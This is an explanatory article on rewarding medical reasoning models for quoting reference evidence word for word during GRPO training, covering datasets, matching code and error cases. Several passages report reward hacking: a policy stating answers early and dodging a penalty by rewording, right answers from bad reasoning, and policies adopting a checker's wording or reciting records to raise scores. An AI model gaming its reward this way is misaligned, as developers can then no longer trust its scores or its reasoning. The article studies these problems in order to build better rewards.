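# Matching evidence word for word as a reward in reinforcement learning for medical reasoning

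## Why a correct answer is not enough to reward

Evidence matching is a method for training language models to reason about medical questions. For each question, developers list in advance the findings or facts that a sound answer should use. A program then searches the model's written reasoning for the exact wording of each item and rewards the model for each match. The method is meant to address a weakness in the usual training, which rewards only the final answer.

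A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by scoring outputs that the model writes and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the score the reward. The reasoning trace is the text that the policy writes before its final answer.

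The reward can come from human raders or from a neural network trained to imitate them. A verifiable reward comes instead from a fixed check against a known reference, such as an answer key. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), training with verifiable rewards has worked best where a program can check quality directly, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Real medical outcomes are hard to use as a reward because they arrive late and have many causes, but medical examinations have answer keys. MedQA, a collection of questions from the United States medical licensing examination, has 10,178 training questions, and a program can mark each output by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one.

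The medical work took its method from mathematics and programming. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model with two rules, one rewarding a correct final answer and the other rewarding the model for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. They left the reasoning itself unconstrained because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They also did not use neural networks as graders on reasoning tasks, because they had observed that such graders are open to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to earn the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose.

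### How GRPO works

The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, *DeepSeekMath*. Most of the medical systems described below use it too. One round of training on one question goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of *G* outputs for the same question. Guo and colleagues used 16; medical projects have used between five and eight.
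2. The reward function scores each output, which gives the rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
5. It updates the policy, making the better outputs more probable and the worse ones less so.

Steps 3 and 4 produce the advantage, which is how far an output's reward lies above or below its group's average, in standard deviations:

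$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For the update, let ρ_i be the probability of output *i* under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the group average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

The clip removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1, so that one batch of outputs does not change the policy too much. Guo and colleagues also subtract a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The updated policy then writes new outputs and the cycle repeats. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves about half the memory according to *Gazal-R1* (Adly,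 Samy and Fawzy, 2025).

The advantage is relative, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every output earns the same reward. Each output also has a single advantage, which applies equally to every token of the trace and to the final letter. If a right letter earns 1 and a wrong one 0, all the right outputs in a group have the same advantage, whether the trace is a careful diagnosis or nonsense.

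A reward that depends only on the final answer is an outcome reward. *FaithMed* (2026) formally defines this reward for a model that works over several turns as 0 at every turn before the last, then 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A process reward depends on the content of the reasoning trace. Rewards for correct formatting fit neither description well, since they depend on the tags around the reasoning and not on the text between them.

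### What answer-only rewards achieved

In *Med-RLVR*, an early medical test from Microsoft Research, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on MedQA questions with more than four options. The model had not been trained to follow instructions. The reward was −1 for an output in the wrong format, 0 for a correctly formatted wrong answer and 1 for a correctly formatted right answer. For comparison, they also trained the same starting model by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate the correct answers. The two models did about equally well on MedQA. On 818 health questions from another examination set, which neither had trained on, the reinforcement-learning model was about 8 percentage points more accurate. It had also begun to write out its reasoning without being shown any examples.

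The traces were less impressive than the scores. At one stage of training, the policy began stating the answer at the start of the trace and cut the reasoning to almost nothing. In a case about a man with itchy, watery eyes, the whole trace was one sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment. When Zhang and colleagues penalised this, the policy still revealed the answer early but in different words. Reasoning later returned in a shorter form, though some outputs still used the shortcut.

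Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, used an even simpler reward. Their model, AlphaMed, earned 1 for a correct, properly formatted final letter and 0 for anything else. They trained it by GRPO on 19,178 examination questions, with eight outputs per question and no worked examples of reasoning. Training raised the accuracy of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 58.72% to 76.19% on MedQA and from 13.02% to 22.14% on MedXpertQA, the hardest of their six test sets and one that supplied no training questions. The 70-billion-parameter version improved from 78.42% to 87.52% on MedQA and from 21.32% to 32.56% on MedXpertQA.

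So answer-only training works for answering exam questions, but it is less clear whether it improves reasoning. The AlphaMed team trained a model only on questions that the original model already got right at least 80% of the time. It still matched or beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which had learned from reasoning written by GPT-4o, on several benchmarks. They argued that if a model can score that well without training on hard questions, the score may not reflect genuine reasoning. Developers have kept using such rewards. For example, *InfiMed2* (2026), a medical model for text and images, bases 90% of the reward on the answer and 10% on the format.

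### Right answers from bad reasoning

With four options, a policy that picks at random is right a quarter of the time. In a group of eight outputs, it will produce at least one right answer about 90% of the time, and GRPO will then make whatever trace came before that answer more probable. The effect of lucky guesses should average out over thousands of questions, which helps explain why AlphaMed improved at all, but the effect of a shortcut does not. If a policy has learned that a certain phrase in an exam question usually goes with a certain drug, it will keep being right for a bad reason, and training will reinforce the shortcut each time.

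*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a correctness reward cannot separate a lucky prediction from a sound one. The difference matters in a clinic because the next patient may not fit the pattern behind a lucky prediction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* gives the example of a medication decision, whose correctness may depend on first checking the patient's kidney function, allergies and other drugs.

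Adly and colleagues at TachyHealth encountered this problem while training Gazal-R1, a medical model with 32 billion parameters. Their GRPO stage used only multiple-choice questions, and its reward covered accuracy, format, length and repetition but not the medical content of the reasoning. They observed that complex medical problems in this format often have simple, guessable answers, and that the model could reach the right letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. They call this "false positive verification" but don't report how often it occurred in their model.

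They also partly blame GRPO, and suggest that PPO with a process-aware reward model could do better. I think this confuses the algorithm with the reward.

GRPO works with any score, including one for the reasoning trace. PPO did not prevent the Med-RLVR policy from stating its answers early.

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes one case in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer, and another in which partly correct reasoning led to a wrong one. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors such as settling on a diagnosis too soon in 89 of 1,008 evaluations of reasoning traces (8.8%). The rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst. These figures include traces with both right and wrong answers, so they do not measure how many correct answers came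 from bad reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding only the answer can also worsen a model's use of evidence. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, trained models to judge how strongly published research links a gene to a disease. They scored both the verdict and the evidence behind it, using F1 for the evidence, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses true evidence or reports false evidence. With an outcome reward alone, their smallest model, directing specialised sub-agents, rose in accuracy from 0.314 to 0.786, but its evidence F1 fell from 0.353 to 0.184. F1 fell in all six combinations of model size and set-up, though the share of cases with a perfect evidence list rose in four of them. Adding a process reward raised the smallest model's F1 to 0.501, with an accuracy of 0.750.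 That reward compared structured calls to the sub-agents with a reference list rather than searching for strings in prose, so the result supports rewarding the process in general but is only weak evidence about word-for-word matching.

### The infertility-care study

The most direct comparison with physicians' judgement comes from a hospital in Chengdu, China. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) used 8,201 patient records. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter medical model to write out its reasoning and then a diagnosis and treatment plan. They then trained that model further with GRPO to produce a second model. The reward covered four final fields: the type of infertility, the assisted-reproduction strategy, the regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose of the stimulating hormone. It did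 not depend on the reasoning.

A program scored both models on 821 held-out cases. Two specialists, who did not know which model had written each response, then reviewed 100 cases. They rated the responses and picked the best of three options, which were the two models' responses and the plan from the patient's chart with a written rationale added.

| Measure | Supervised model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
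| Average accuracy on three categorical fields | 76.69% | 77.14% |
| Accuracy on assisted-reproduction strategy | 73.81% | 76.49% |
| Accuracy on stimulation regimen | 63.70% | 62.36% |
| Mean error in starting dose (international units) | 43.88 | 44.94 |
| Physicians' rating of reasoning (1 to 5) | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Physicians' rating of treatment feasibility (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Responses with unsupported content | 18.5% | 15% |
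| Chosen as best response | 51.2% | 26.2% |

The physicians preferred the supervised model, which had not gone through GRPO, by about two to one. But the "paradox" in the title should be interpreted cautiously. GRPO did reduce unsupported content, but average accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point, and two of the four rewarded fields got slightly worse. The differences in ratings narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (*P* = .07 for reasoning and .06 for feasibility). The preference for the supervised model was significant, but it came largely from one reviewer, who favoured that model 77.5% of the time, while the other reviewer favoured it 54% of the time. Both reviewers were also authors of the study, and their agreement on the ratings was weak.

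Liu and colleagues rightly call the clinical findings exploratory. They suggest that a reward for final fields gave the policy no incentive to preserve the reasoning that physicians were reading, which is plausible. But they did not train a version with a process reward, so the study cannot show that one would have helped.

### Searching the trace for evidence

*Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* observes that physicians judge medical advice partly by whether the reasoning takes account of all the relevant facts about the patient. Physicians could not feasibly grade every reasoning trace during training, since AlphaMed's run alone produced more than 150,000 outputs. A neural grader could handle that volume, but it brings back the reward hacking that worried Guo and colleagues. Evidence matching keeps the fixed check and applies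 it to the trace.

A reward for matching evidence is normally added to the answer reward. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, point out that reasoning can follow a clinical guideline faithfully and still not determine the right answer for a particular patient. Their system therefore rewards the reasoning only when the answer is correct. It scores the reasoning by word overlap, a looser test than searching for exact phrases.

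One of the MedQA questions used for Med-RLVR shows how the strict version would work. A 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, has had burning on urination for a day. She has no fever, and no tenderness over the kidneys. The question asks for the best treatment, and the correct option is E, nitrofurantoin. A developer could copy three evidence spans from the text of the case to serve as its reference evidence:

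- "22 weeks gestation"
- "burning upon urination"
- "absence of costovertebral angle tenderness"

The first span affects which antibiotics are safe, the second points to a urinary infection, and the third makes a kidney infection less likely. Suppose one trace reads: "Burning upon urination suggests a bladder infection, and the absence of costovertebral angle tenderness argues against spread to the kidneys. At 22 weeks gestation, doxycycline and ciprofloxacin are poor choices." Another reads: "Nitrofurantoin is the usual answer here." Both outputs end in E, so an outcome reward scores them equally. A case-insensitive search for each span finds all three in the first trace and none in the second, so the evidence coverage, the share of the reference evidence found in the trace, is 1 for the first output and 0 for the second. However, the search cannot show whether the policy used those findings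 to reach its answer.

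## Where the reference evidence comes from

In the nitrofurantoin example, all three evidence spans came from the text of the case. The argument also needed the fact that doxycycline and ciprofloxacin are poor choices in pregnancy, which the case did not contain. A developer could add that fact to the list, but it would be much harder to match word for word.

When the prompt includes the evidence, as part of a patient's record or a retrieved article, the policy only has to copy the exact string that the program will search for. Otherwise, it has to recall the fact from its own knowledge and happen to word it as the list does. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies, groups "myocardial infarction", "heart attack" and "MI" under one concept. An exact substring match for the first name fails on the other two, and full sentences can vary in many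 more ways. If no output in a group contains the stored wording, the item contributes nothing to training.

Strict matching suits evidence in the prompt much better than evidence outside it because the policy can easily copy it, but this also lets the policy earn the reward by reciting the record. Developers can make the lists of reference evidence from clinicians' annotations, have a language model extract the spans, or start from known facts and write a question based on them.

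### Evidence marked by clinicians

Medical coders turn patients' records into billing codes and must be able to point to the text behind each code. For *MDACE* (2023), Cheng, Jafari and colleagues hired four professional coders to highlight that text in MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records. Two coded hospital stays (inpatient charts) and two coded physicians' services (professional-fee charts). The corpus stores the position of every highlight, so a program can recover the exact string. *Code Like Humans* (2025) still counts MDACE among the very few public resources that mark evidence at this level of detail in long clinical notes. But the evidence for a billing code is often just the name of the condition, such as "asthma", which is little use as a premise in a diagnostic argument.

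The annotations in *DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) are closer to what is needed to reward reasoning. The researchers used 511 notes from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, and removed any text that revealed the final diagnosis. Nine physicians marked the observations that supported the diagnosis, explained why, and linked each observation to a step in a diagnostic graph based on clinical guidelines. Three senior experts checked the annotations.

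*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) introduces ArchEHR-QA, a corpus that pairs patients' questions from a health forum with excerpts from hospital notes. Its annotators instead labelled whole sentences, each as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition has grown from 134 to 167 cases, and systems must find the minimal set of supporting sentences.

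| Corpus | Compiled by | Size | Marked evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDACE, inpatient | Cheng and colleagues | 302 charts | 3,934 spans | α = 0.53 at first, 0.97 after review |
| MDACE, professional-fee | Cheng and colleagues | 52 charts | 5,563 spans | α = 0.24 at first, 0.96 after review |
| DiReCT | Wang and colleagues | 511 notes, 25 disease categories | 8.5 observations per note on average | Not reported |
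| ArchEHR-QA, first edition | Soni and Demner-Fushman | 134 cases | 6.6 essential sentences per case on average | Reviewers kept 77.1% of labels, then 84.7% |

The α in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The lower MDACE figures come from the two coders in each team marking the same three charts independently. The coders then discussed their differences, and a supervisor settled any that remained. The higher figures were measured after this step, so they show that the coders could reach agreement but not that another pair would produce the same list. Some of the initial disagreement would not matter for a reward, because the coders had highlighted the same or similar evidence in different parts of a chart. The ArchEHR-QA percentages probably overstate agreement too, because the reviewers were editing labels they could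 already see.

### Extraction by a language model

AlphaMed trained on many times more questions than DiReCT has notes. Annotating that many cases by hand would be expensive, so the obvious alternative is to have a large language model propose the spans and a program check them. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChestPheNoT*, did this for chest X-ray reports:

1. They sampled about 22,000 reports from a public database.
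2. CheXbert, an existing labelling program, marked each of 13 findings as present, absent or uncertain. The team dropped findings that a report did not mention.
3. A language model with 72 billion parameters proposed supporting spans for each remaining finding.
4. A program discarded every proposed span that was not an exact substring of the report.
5. The team kept a finding only if at least one of its spans survived.

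The check in step 4 keeps invented quotations off the list. It cannot add evidence that the large model overlooked, and it rejects a correct observation if the model has tidied up the wording. CheXbert's mistakes also carry over into the data.

Yu and colleagues then trained small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, to produce findings and evidence themselves. The model writes five outputs per report, and the system keeps a finding and its status if at least three outputs agree on them. The system searches the report for each evidence span, ignoring only differences in spacing. It widens the spans it finds to the full sentence and discards the rest. If it cannot locate any of a finding's spans, it still reports the finding, with the model's original wording and a flag. For reference evidence, the stricter rule from step 5 makes more sense, because a policy cannot copy a string that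 is not in the source.

On reports from the database used in training, 99.9% of the trained models' spans were exact substrings before any correction. Exact matches were less common on reports from the US National Institutes of Health, which have extra spaces around punctuation, but the team aligned all but 0.7% of the spans with the text.

A span can be in the report and still be poor evidence. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the cited text supported each finding in 200 of the NIH reports. It accepted 89% of the spans for findings marked present and 96% for those marked absent, but only 42% for those marked uncertain. The low figure is partly an artefact, because the small model often cited words such as "stable", which count as a sign of uncertainty under the human annotation scheme but not under the instructions given to GPT-4.1. No radiologist checked these judgements.

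The team also used GRPO, but rewarded only the findings, their status and the output format. ChestPheNoT therefore shows how to make a verbatim list, but provides no evidence about training with one. A developer could adapt the method to examination questions by giving the large model the case and the correct answer, then asking it for the spans that support the answer. Clinicians should still check a sample of the spans for relevance.

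### Facts from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, myocardial infarction". Triples that share a concept join up into a path. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, started with a path through a graph built from UMLS and had a language model write the question to fit:

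1. A program picks a starting concept, favouring those that it has used least.
2. It takes one to three random steps through the graph without revisiting a concept.
3. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash receives the path and writes a patient vignette with a four-option question. Answering it should require the whole path.
4. Filters remove badly formatted questions and those whose wrong options are too similar to each other or to the right one.
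5. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a reasoning trace that follows the path.
6. Two models check that the answer follows from the vignette and the path, and that the path supports every claim in the trace. Both must approve.

This produced 24,000 questions, each with a ready-made list of facts. Dedhia and colleagues used them for supervised fine-tuning, not as a source of rewards. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) later used the concepts on each path as reference evidence for reinforcement learning, but scored them by word overlap rather than exact substring match.

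The vignette usually describes some of the concepts without naming them, so the model has to supply those names from its own knowledge. But the names are short, standard terms, which it is more likely to reproduce exactly than a sentence from a textbook.

The checks don't catch every mismatch between a path and its question. Dedhia and colleagues generated the model's test questions in the same way, and one is based on a path from pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis (a rare disease in which tiny stones form in the lungs) to pulmonary hypertension to its treatment, nitric oxide. The question asks for the most appropriate therapy, but nitric oxide is not an option and the correct answer is sildenafil. In the parts of the trace that the paper prints, the model names the first two concepts and reaches sildenafil without mentioning nitric oxide. If all three concepts were the reference evidence,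 that reasoning's coverage would be only two-thirds. One possible weakness of the checks is that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions and was also one of the two models that checked them.

The graph also limits what a list can contain. Dedhia and colleagues restricted their training questions to three steps because longer paths often ran through weak or meaningless relations. They also acknowledge that the graph's closed vocabulary limits the concepts the questions can cover. Wang and colleagues note that the UMLS graph lacks details such as diagnostic thresholds and drug doses, so their physicians built new graphs from guidelines.

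### Faults in the lists

The most common fault is probably incomplete lists. Coders normally stop once they have enough evidence for a code and ignore equally good evidence elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues let the inpatient coders work this way but asked the professional-fee coders to mark everything. The inpatient charts average 13 spans for 11 codes, or about 1.2 per code. The professional-fee charts have 107 spans for 31 codes, or about 3.4 per code. The two kinds of billing follow different rules, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. If a list includes only the evidence the annotator found first, a trace that cites equally good evidence gets no reward for it.

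Sometimes the evidence is missing from the record. In 73 of the DiReCT notes, the physicians could not find enough support for the final diagnosis, so they added one plausible observation to each, such as a culture result in a case of bacterial pneumonia. If a developer paired the original note with the amended evidence list, the policy would have to copy text that was not in its input. Given only the original notes and the sequence of possible diagnoses, GPT-4 Turbo still reached the recorded diagnosis in 24 of the 73 cases. Some of the evidence it cited was irrational, such as a cough as proof of bacterial pneumonia.

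Experts also disagree about which evidence an argument needs. In the first review of ArchEHR-QA, clinicians changed 797 of 3,450 sentence labels, and about two-thirds of the changes removed a sentence from the essential category. In the second review, more than half of the 576 changes downgraded an essential sentence to supplementary. In one case, the question is why a man needed emergency surgery on his aorta. His two cardiac arrests are labeled supplementary in the final version, but the clinician who wrote the model answer cited them.

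A single diagnosis can also have several valid arguments. Another question from Dedhia and colleagues concerns a woman with migraines who takes a contraceptive pill and has small abnormalities on a brain scan. The reference path runs from the hormone in the pill to stroke and then to gliosis, a form of scarring in the brain. Their model reached gliosis mainly through the migraines and small, silent injuries from poor blood flow. That argument may be just as reasonable, but it would miss some of the evidence on the reference list. Developers could store several lists for one question and score each trace against the closest, but someone would have to write those lists.

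Span length also matters. MDACE spans average about two tokens, and coders sometimes left out important words, marking only "effusions" where the note had "bilateral pleural effusions". The shorter string would also match a trace about effusions around the heart, or one containing "no effusions". Long spans can be too hard to match. One essential sentence in ArchEHR-QA is 31 words long and includes the width and material of the surgical graft. Under strict matching, a policy would have to reproduce the whole sentence to get credit for recognizing that the aneurysm had ruptured. ChestPheNoT widens spans to full sentences, which helps a person check a finding but would make the spans poor targets for a reward.

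### Questions that need only one item

A list of four evidence items is misleading if one of them is enough to answer the question. The policy could reason well from that item alone, and the reward would still push it to recite the other three. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, screened their training data for this problem. Their system learns to collect evidence from long documents, and the data are general rather than medical questions.

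The screen uses a second language model, the verifier, which does not change during training. Let ℓ(*Q*, *E*) be the verifier's average loss per token on the correct answer, given question *Q* and evidence *E*. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to each token, so it is low when the verifier expects the right answer. The value of the evidence is the proportion of the loss that it removes:

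$$V(Q,E)=\frac{\ell(Q,\varnothing)-\ell(Q,E)}{\ell(Q,\varnothing)+\epsilon}$$

Here ∅ means no evidence, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If *G* is the full reference list and *g*ᵢ is one item on it, Gao and Marttinen discard the question when

$$\max_i V(Q,\{g_i\}) > 0.8\,V(Q,G)$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 with no evidence and 0.5 with the full list. The full list then has a value of 0.75, ignoring ε, and the cut-off is 0.60. If one item alone lowers the loss to 0.7, its value is 0.65, which exceeds the cut-off, so the question is removed.

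Gao and Marttinen did not test how much this filter contributed to their results. In medicine it could remove many realistic questions, because some diseases have a single decisive test. A developer could instead keep such a question and cut its evidence list down to the decisive item. The filter may also be unreliable when the verifier already predicts the answer well without the evidence, because evidence can then reduce its loss only slightly.

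### From a case note to four spans

The heart failure graph in DiReCT can guide the choice of spans for a new case. Consider this invented note:

> A 74-year-old woman with hypertension has had exertional breathlessness for two months and now sleeps on three pillows. Her ankles are swollen. Blood tests show an NT-proBNP of 900 pg/mL. Echocardiography shows an ejection fraction of 60% and a left atrial volume index of 42 mL/m².

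NT-proBNP is a substance the heart releases under strain. The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and the left atrial volume index measures the size of the left atrium, which feeds the ventricle. The correct answer to the question is a diagnosis of heart failure with preserved ejection fraction. In the graph, four steps lead to this diagnosis, and each has a corresponding span in the note.

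| Evidence span | Step it supports | Criterion in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| "exertional breathlessness" | Suspected heart failure | Breathlessness is a symptom |
| "NT-proBNP of 900 pg/mL" | Strongly suspected heart failure | Above 125 pg/mL |
| "left atrial volume index of 42" | Heart failure | Above 34 mL/m² |
| "ejection fraction of 60%" | Preserved ejection fraction | Above 50% |

The measurements need their values because "ejection fraction" alone would also match a trace with an ejection fraction of 30%. The third span stops before the unit because a policy might write "m2" instead of "m²". The list leaves out the three pillows because physicians call this symptom orthopnoea, and a good trace might well use that word. It also leaves out the thresholds because they are not in the note, so the policy would have to supply them from knowledge. No single span is enough to determine the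 answer. For example, an ejection fraction of 60% is normal and points to this diagnosis only alongside the other findings.

Other lists would still be reasonable. Swollen ankles support the first step about as well as breathlessness does. A trace that started from the ankles and never repeated "exertional breathlessness" would be an equally good argument but have a coverage of only 0.75. The developer could fix this by accepting "ankles are swollen" as an alternative to the first span and counting the pair as one item.

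## How the match is computed and where it errs

The strict test takes only a few lines of code. The main choices are which text to search and how much to clean it first.

A developer can search the whole reasoning trace or only a marked section in which the policy lists its evidence. Searching the whole trace finds evidence wherever the policy uses it, but also rewards the policy for merely restating the case. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends a fixed slot for answers in mathematics, because a program that searches the whole output can pick up the wrong number. A marked evidence section would similarly reduce false matches, but the reward would then depend on a list separate from the argument, and the policy could list the right evidence without using it in its reasoning.

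The program then normalises the text and the spans, which means removing differences that don't affect meaning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, did this when they tested whether language models can back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations from guidelines. Their program changes everything to lower case, makes all quotation marks and dashes alike, reduces each run of spaces to one, and strips out reference markers and list bullets. A similar program for evidence spans could look like this:

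```
normalise(text):
    put Unicode characters into a standard form
    change to lower case
    make all quotation marks alike and all dashes alike
    replace each run of spaces or line breaks with one space

coverage(trace, evidence):
    text = normalise(trace)
    found = 0
    for each item in evidence:
        if text contains normalise(w) for any accepted wording w of item:
            found = found + 1
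    return found / number of items
```

Each item adds at most 1 to the count, no matter how often the trace repeats it. An item can have several accepted wordings, as in the heart failure example.

Suppose a trace for that example reads: "Exertional breathlessness and an NT-proBNP of 900 pg/mL make heart failure likely. The left atrium is large, at 42 mL/m², and an ejection fraction of 60% means this is the preserved type." The program finds three of the four spans, so the coverage is 0.75. It finds the first only because it converts text to lower case. It misses "left atrial volume index of 42", although the trace uses that measurement correctly.

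Normalisation can make a large difference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. In one audit it cites, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one answer checker's failures on inputs it should have handled. Zhang and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model. They told 14 models to copy short quotations from guideline text in the prompt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% of the quotations were exact, and another 23.9% passed after normalisation. All the quotations from Gemini 3.8 Flash were exact.

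A program can also normalise too much. *GRASP* (2026), a system for searching general documents, removes articles and punctuation before comparing strings. That suits the Wikipedia titles it compares, but in medical text it would turn "1.5 mg" into "15 mg", so a trace with ten times the right dose would count as a match.

### Looser tests on the same span

Developers can replace the exact search with a score for partial overlap. Three common scores are:

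- **Word-set overlap**, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in either.
- **N-gram overlap** compares runs of *n* consecutive words. With pairs of words, one version is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in the two texts.
- **ROUGE-L** uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its F1 version is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

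The table applies them to the span "ejection fraction of 60%", counting "60%" as one word.

| Phrase in the trace | Exact substring | Word set | Word pairs | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ejection fraction of 60%" | Pass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "60% ejection fraction" | Fail | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| "LVEF 60%" | Fail | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| "ejection fraction of 30%" | Fail | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

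LVEF is the usual abbreviation for left ventricular ejection fraction, so the second and third phrases are correct. The fourth has the wrong value and would point to a different type of heart failure. Yet it scores higher than "LVEF 60%" on all three looser tests, and higher than "60% ejection fraction" on two of them, so no threshold on any of these tests would accept both correct rewordings and reject the wrong value. The exact search rejects the wrong value and both rewordings.

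These scores also fall as the trace gets longer, because most of its words are unrelated to the span. A developer therefore has to compare the span with one sentence or phrase at a time. Dividing by the length of the span alone would prevent the drop, but ROUGE-L could then match the span to words scattered across several sentences.

*EAGER* (2026), a system for extracting events from general text, shows why developers might still want a looser score. If the reward requires the extracted string to equal the reference, a string with one extra word scores the same as a completely wrong one, so the reward doesn't teach the policy to trim it. *EAGER* adds a reward based on word-set overlap, with a penalty for extra words. If the reference were "burning upon urination" and the model added one word, the score would be 3/4 for overlap minus a penalty of 1/3, or about 0.42. An exact substring search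 of a trace has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't penalize extra words around the span.

Some medical training already uses looser tests than exact matching. *DobicVLM* (2026), which trains a model by GRPO to write chest X-ray reports, gives ROUGE-L a weight of 0.35 in its reward. The score compares the report's conclusion with a reference conclusion and doesn't assess a reasoning trace. Another 0.30 of the weight goes to the fraction of listed anatomical terms that appear in the report. A report that mentions "costophrenic angles" gets credit for the term even if it describes them incorrectly.

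### Sound evidence in different words

String matching sometimes misses evidence that the trace used (a false rejection) or matches text that doesn't state the finding (a false acceptance).

| Stored span | Text in the trace | Error | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "myocardial infarction" | "heart attack" or "MI" | False rejection | Synonym or abbreviation |
| "NT-proBNP of 900 pg/mL" | "NT-proBNP of 900 ng/L" | False rejection | Equivalent unit |
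| "ankles are swollen" | "swollen ankles" | False rejection | Word order |
| "loss of vision" | "no significant loss of vision" | False acceptance | Negation |
| "myocardial infarction" | "her father had a myocardial infarction" | False acceptance | Another person's history |
| "MI" | "vomiting" | False acceptance | Short string inside a longer word |

Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On average, the checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. These figures are for final answers, but evidence in a clinical argument is probably at least as hard to match, because it consists of words rather than numbers.

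The number of wordings a developer would need to store varies greatly between findings. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny et al., 2025) analysed the strings that professional coders highlighted in MDACE. The code for high blood pressure had 133 pieces of evidence but only eight different strings, including "hypertension", "HTN" and "hypertensive". The code for a history of nicotine dependence had 20 pieces of evidence and 19 different strings. A short list of synonyms would cover the first code well but miss most new wordings for the second.

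In GRPO, false rejections can teach the policy to prefer certain words. If two outputs make the same argument but only one uses the stored wording, "myocardial infarction", that output gets the higher advantage. *What Broke & Why* describes the same effect in mathematics, where a model learns to suit the program that reads its answers instead of learning the subject. Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on a property of the output, such as its format or a keyword, and random if it does not. A policy can learn to avoid systematic errors, so false rejections may become rarer during training because the policy has adopted the stored wording, which raises the score without improving the reasoning.

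A policy trained without a reward for quoting will probably paraphrase. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a medical model with a reward based on meaning, and the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's sentences and the evidence that best supported them averaged only 0.34. This suggests that a strict test would miss much of the evidence such a model uses. A reworded sentence can still share a short span with the evidence, though, and the average doesn't show how often that happened.

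Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R³*, rejected exact matching of answers for the same reason. Their model searches medical literature and answers open-ended questions, and they argue that it can express a correct answer through a synonym or paraphrase. They therefore have another language model, DeepSeek-V3, score each answer 2 if fully correct, 1 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Their objection is strong for free-text answers but weaker for evidence spans that the policy can copy from the prompt.

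Lu and colleagues kept set overlap for part of the reasoning reward. They extracted medical entities and relations from the reasoning trace, compared them with those in each of about five reference arguments per question, and used the best score. This allows for several valid arguments, although a language model wrote the references.

### Matches that mean something else

The example about loss of vision comes from *CSI-OMIM*, a search tool for descriptions of genetic diseases. The example about the father comes from *Evaluation of Doc'EDS*, which describes a search tool for French hospital records. *Evaluation of Doc'EDS* also lists rejected diagnoses, as in "endocarditis was excluded", and events that have not happened, such as a blood clot that treatment is meant to prevent. An exact search would accept all of these as mentions of the disease.

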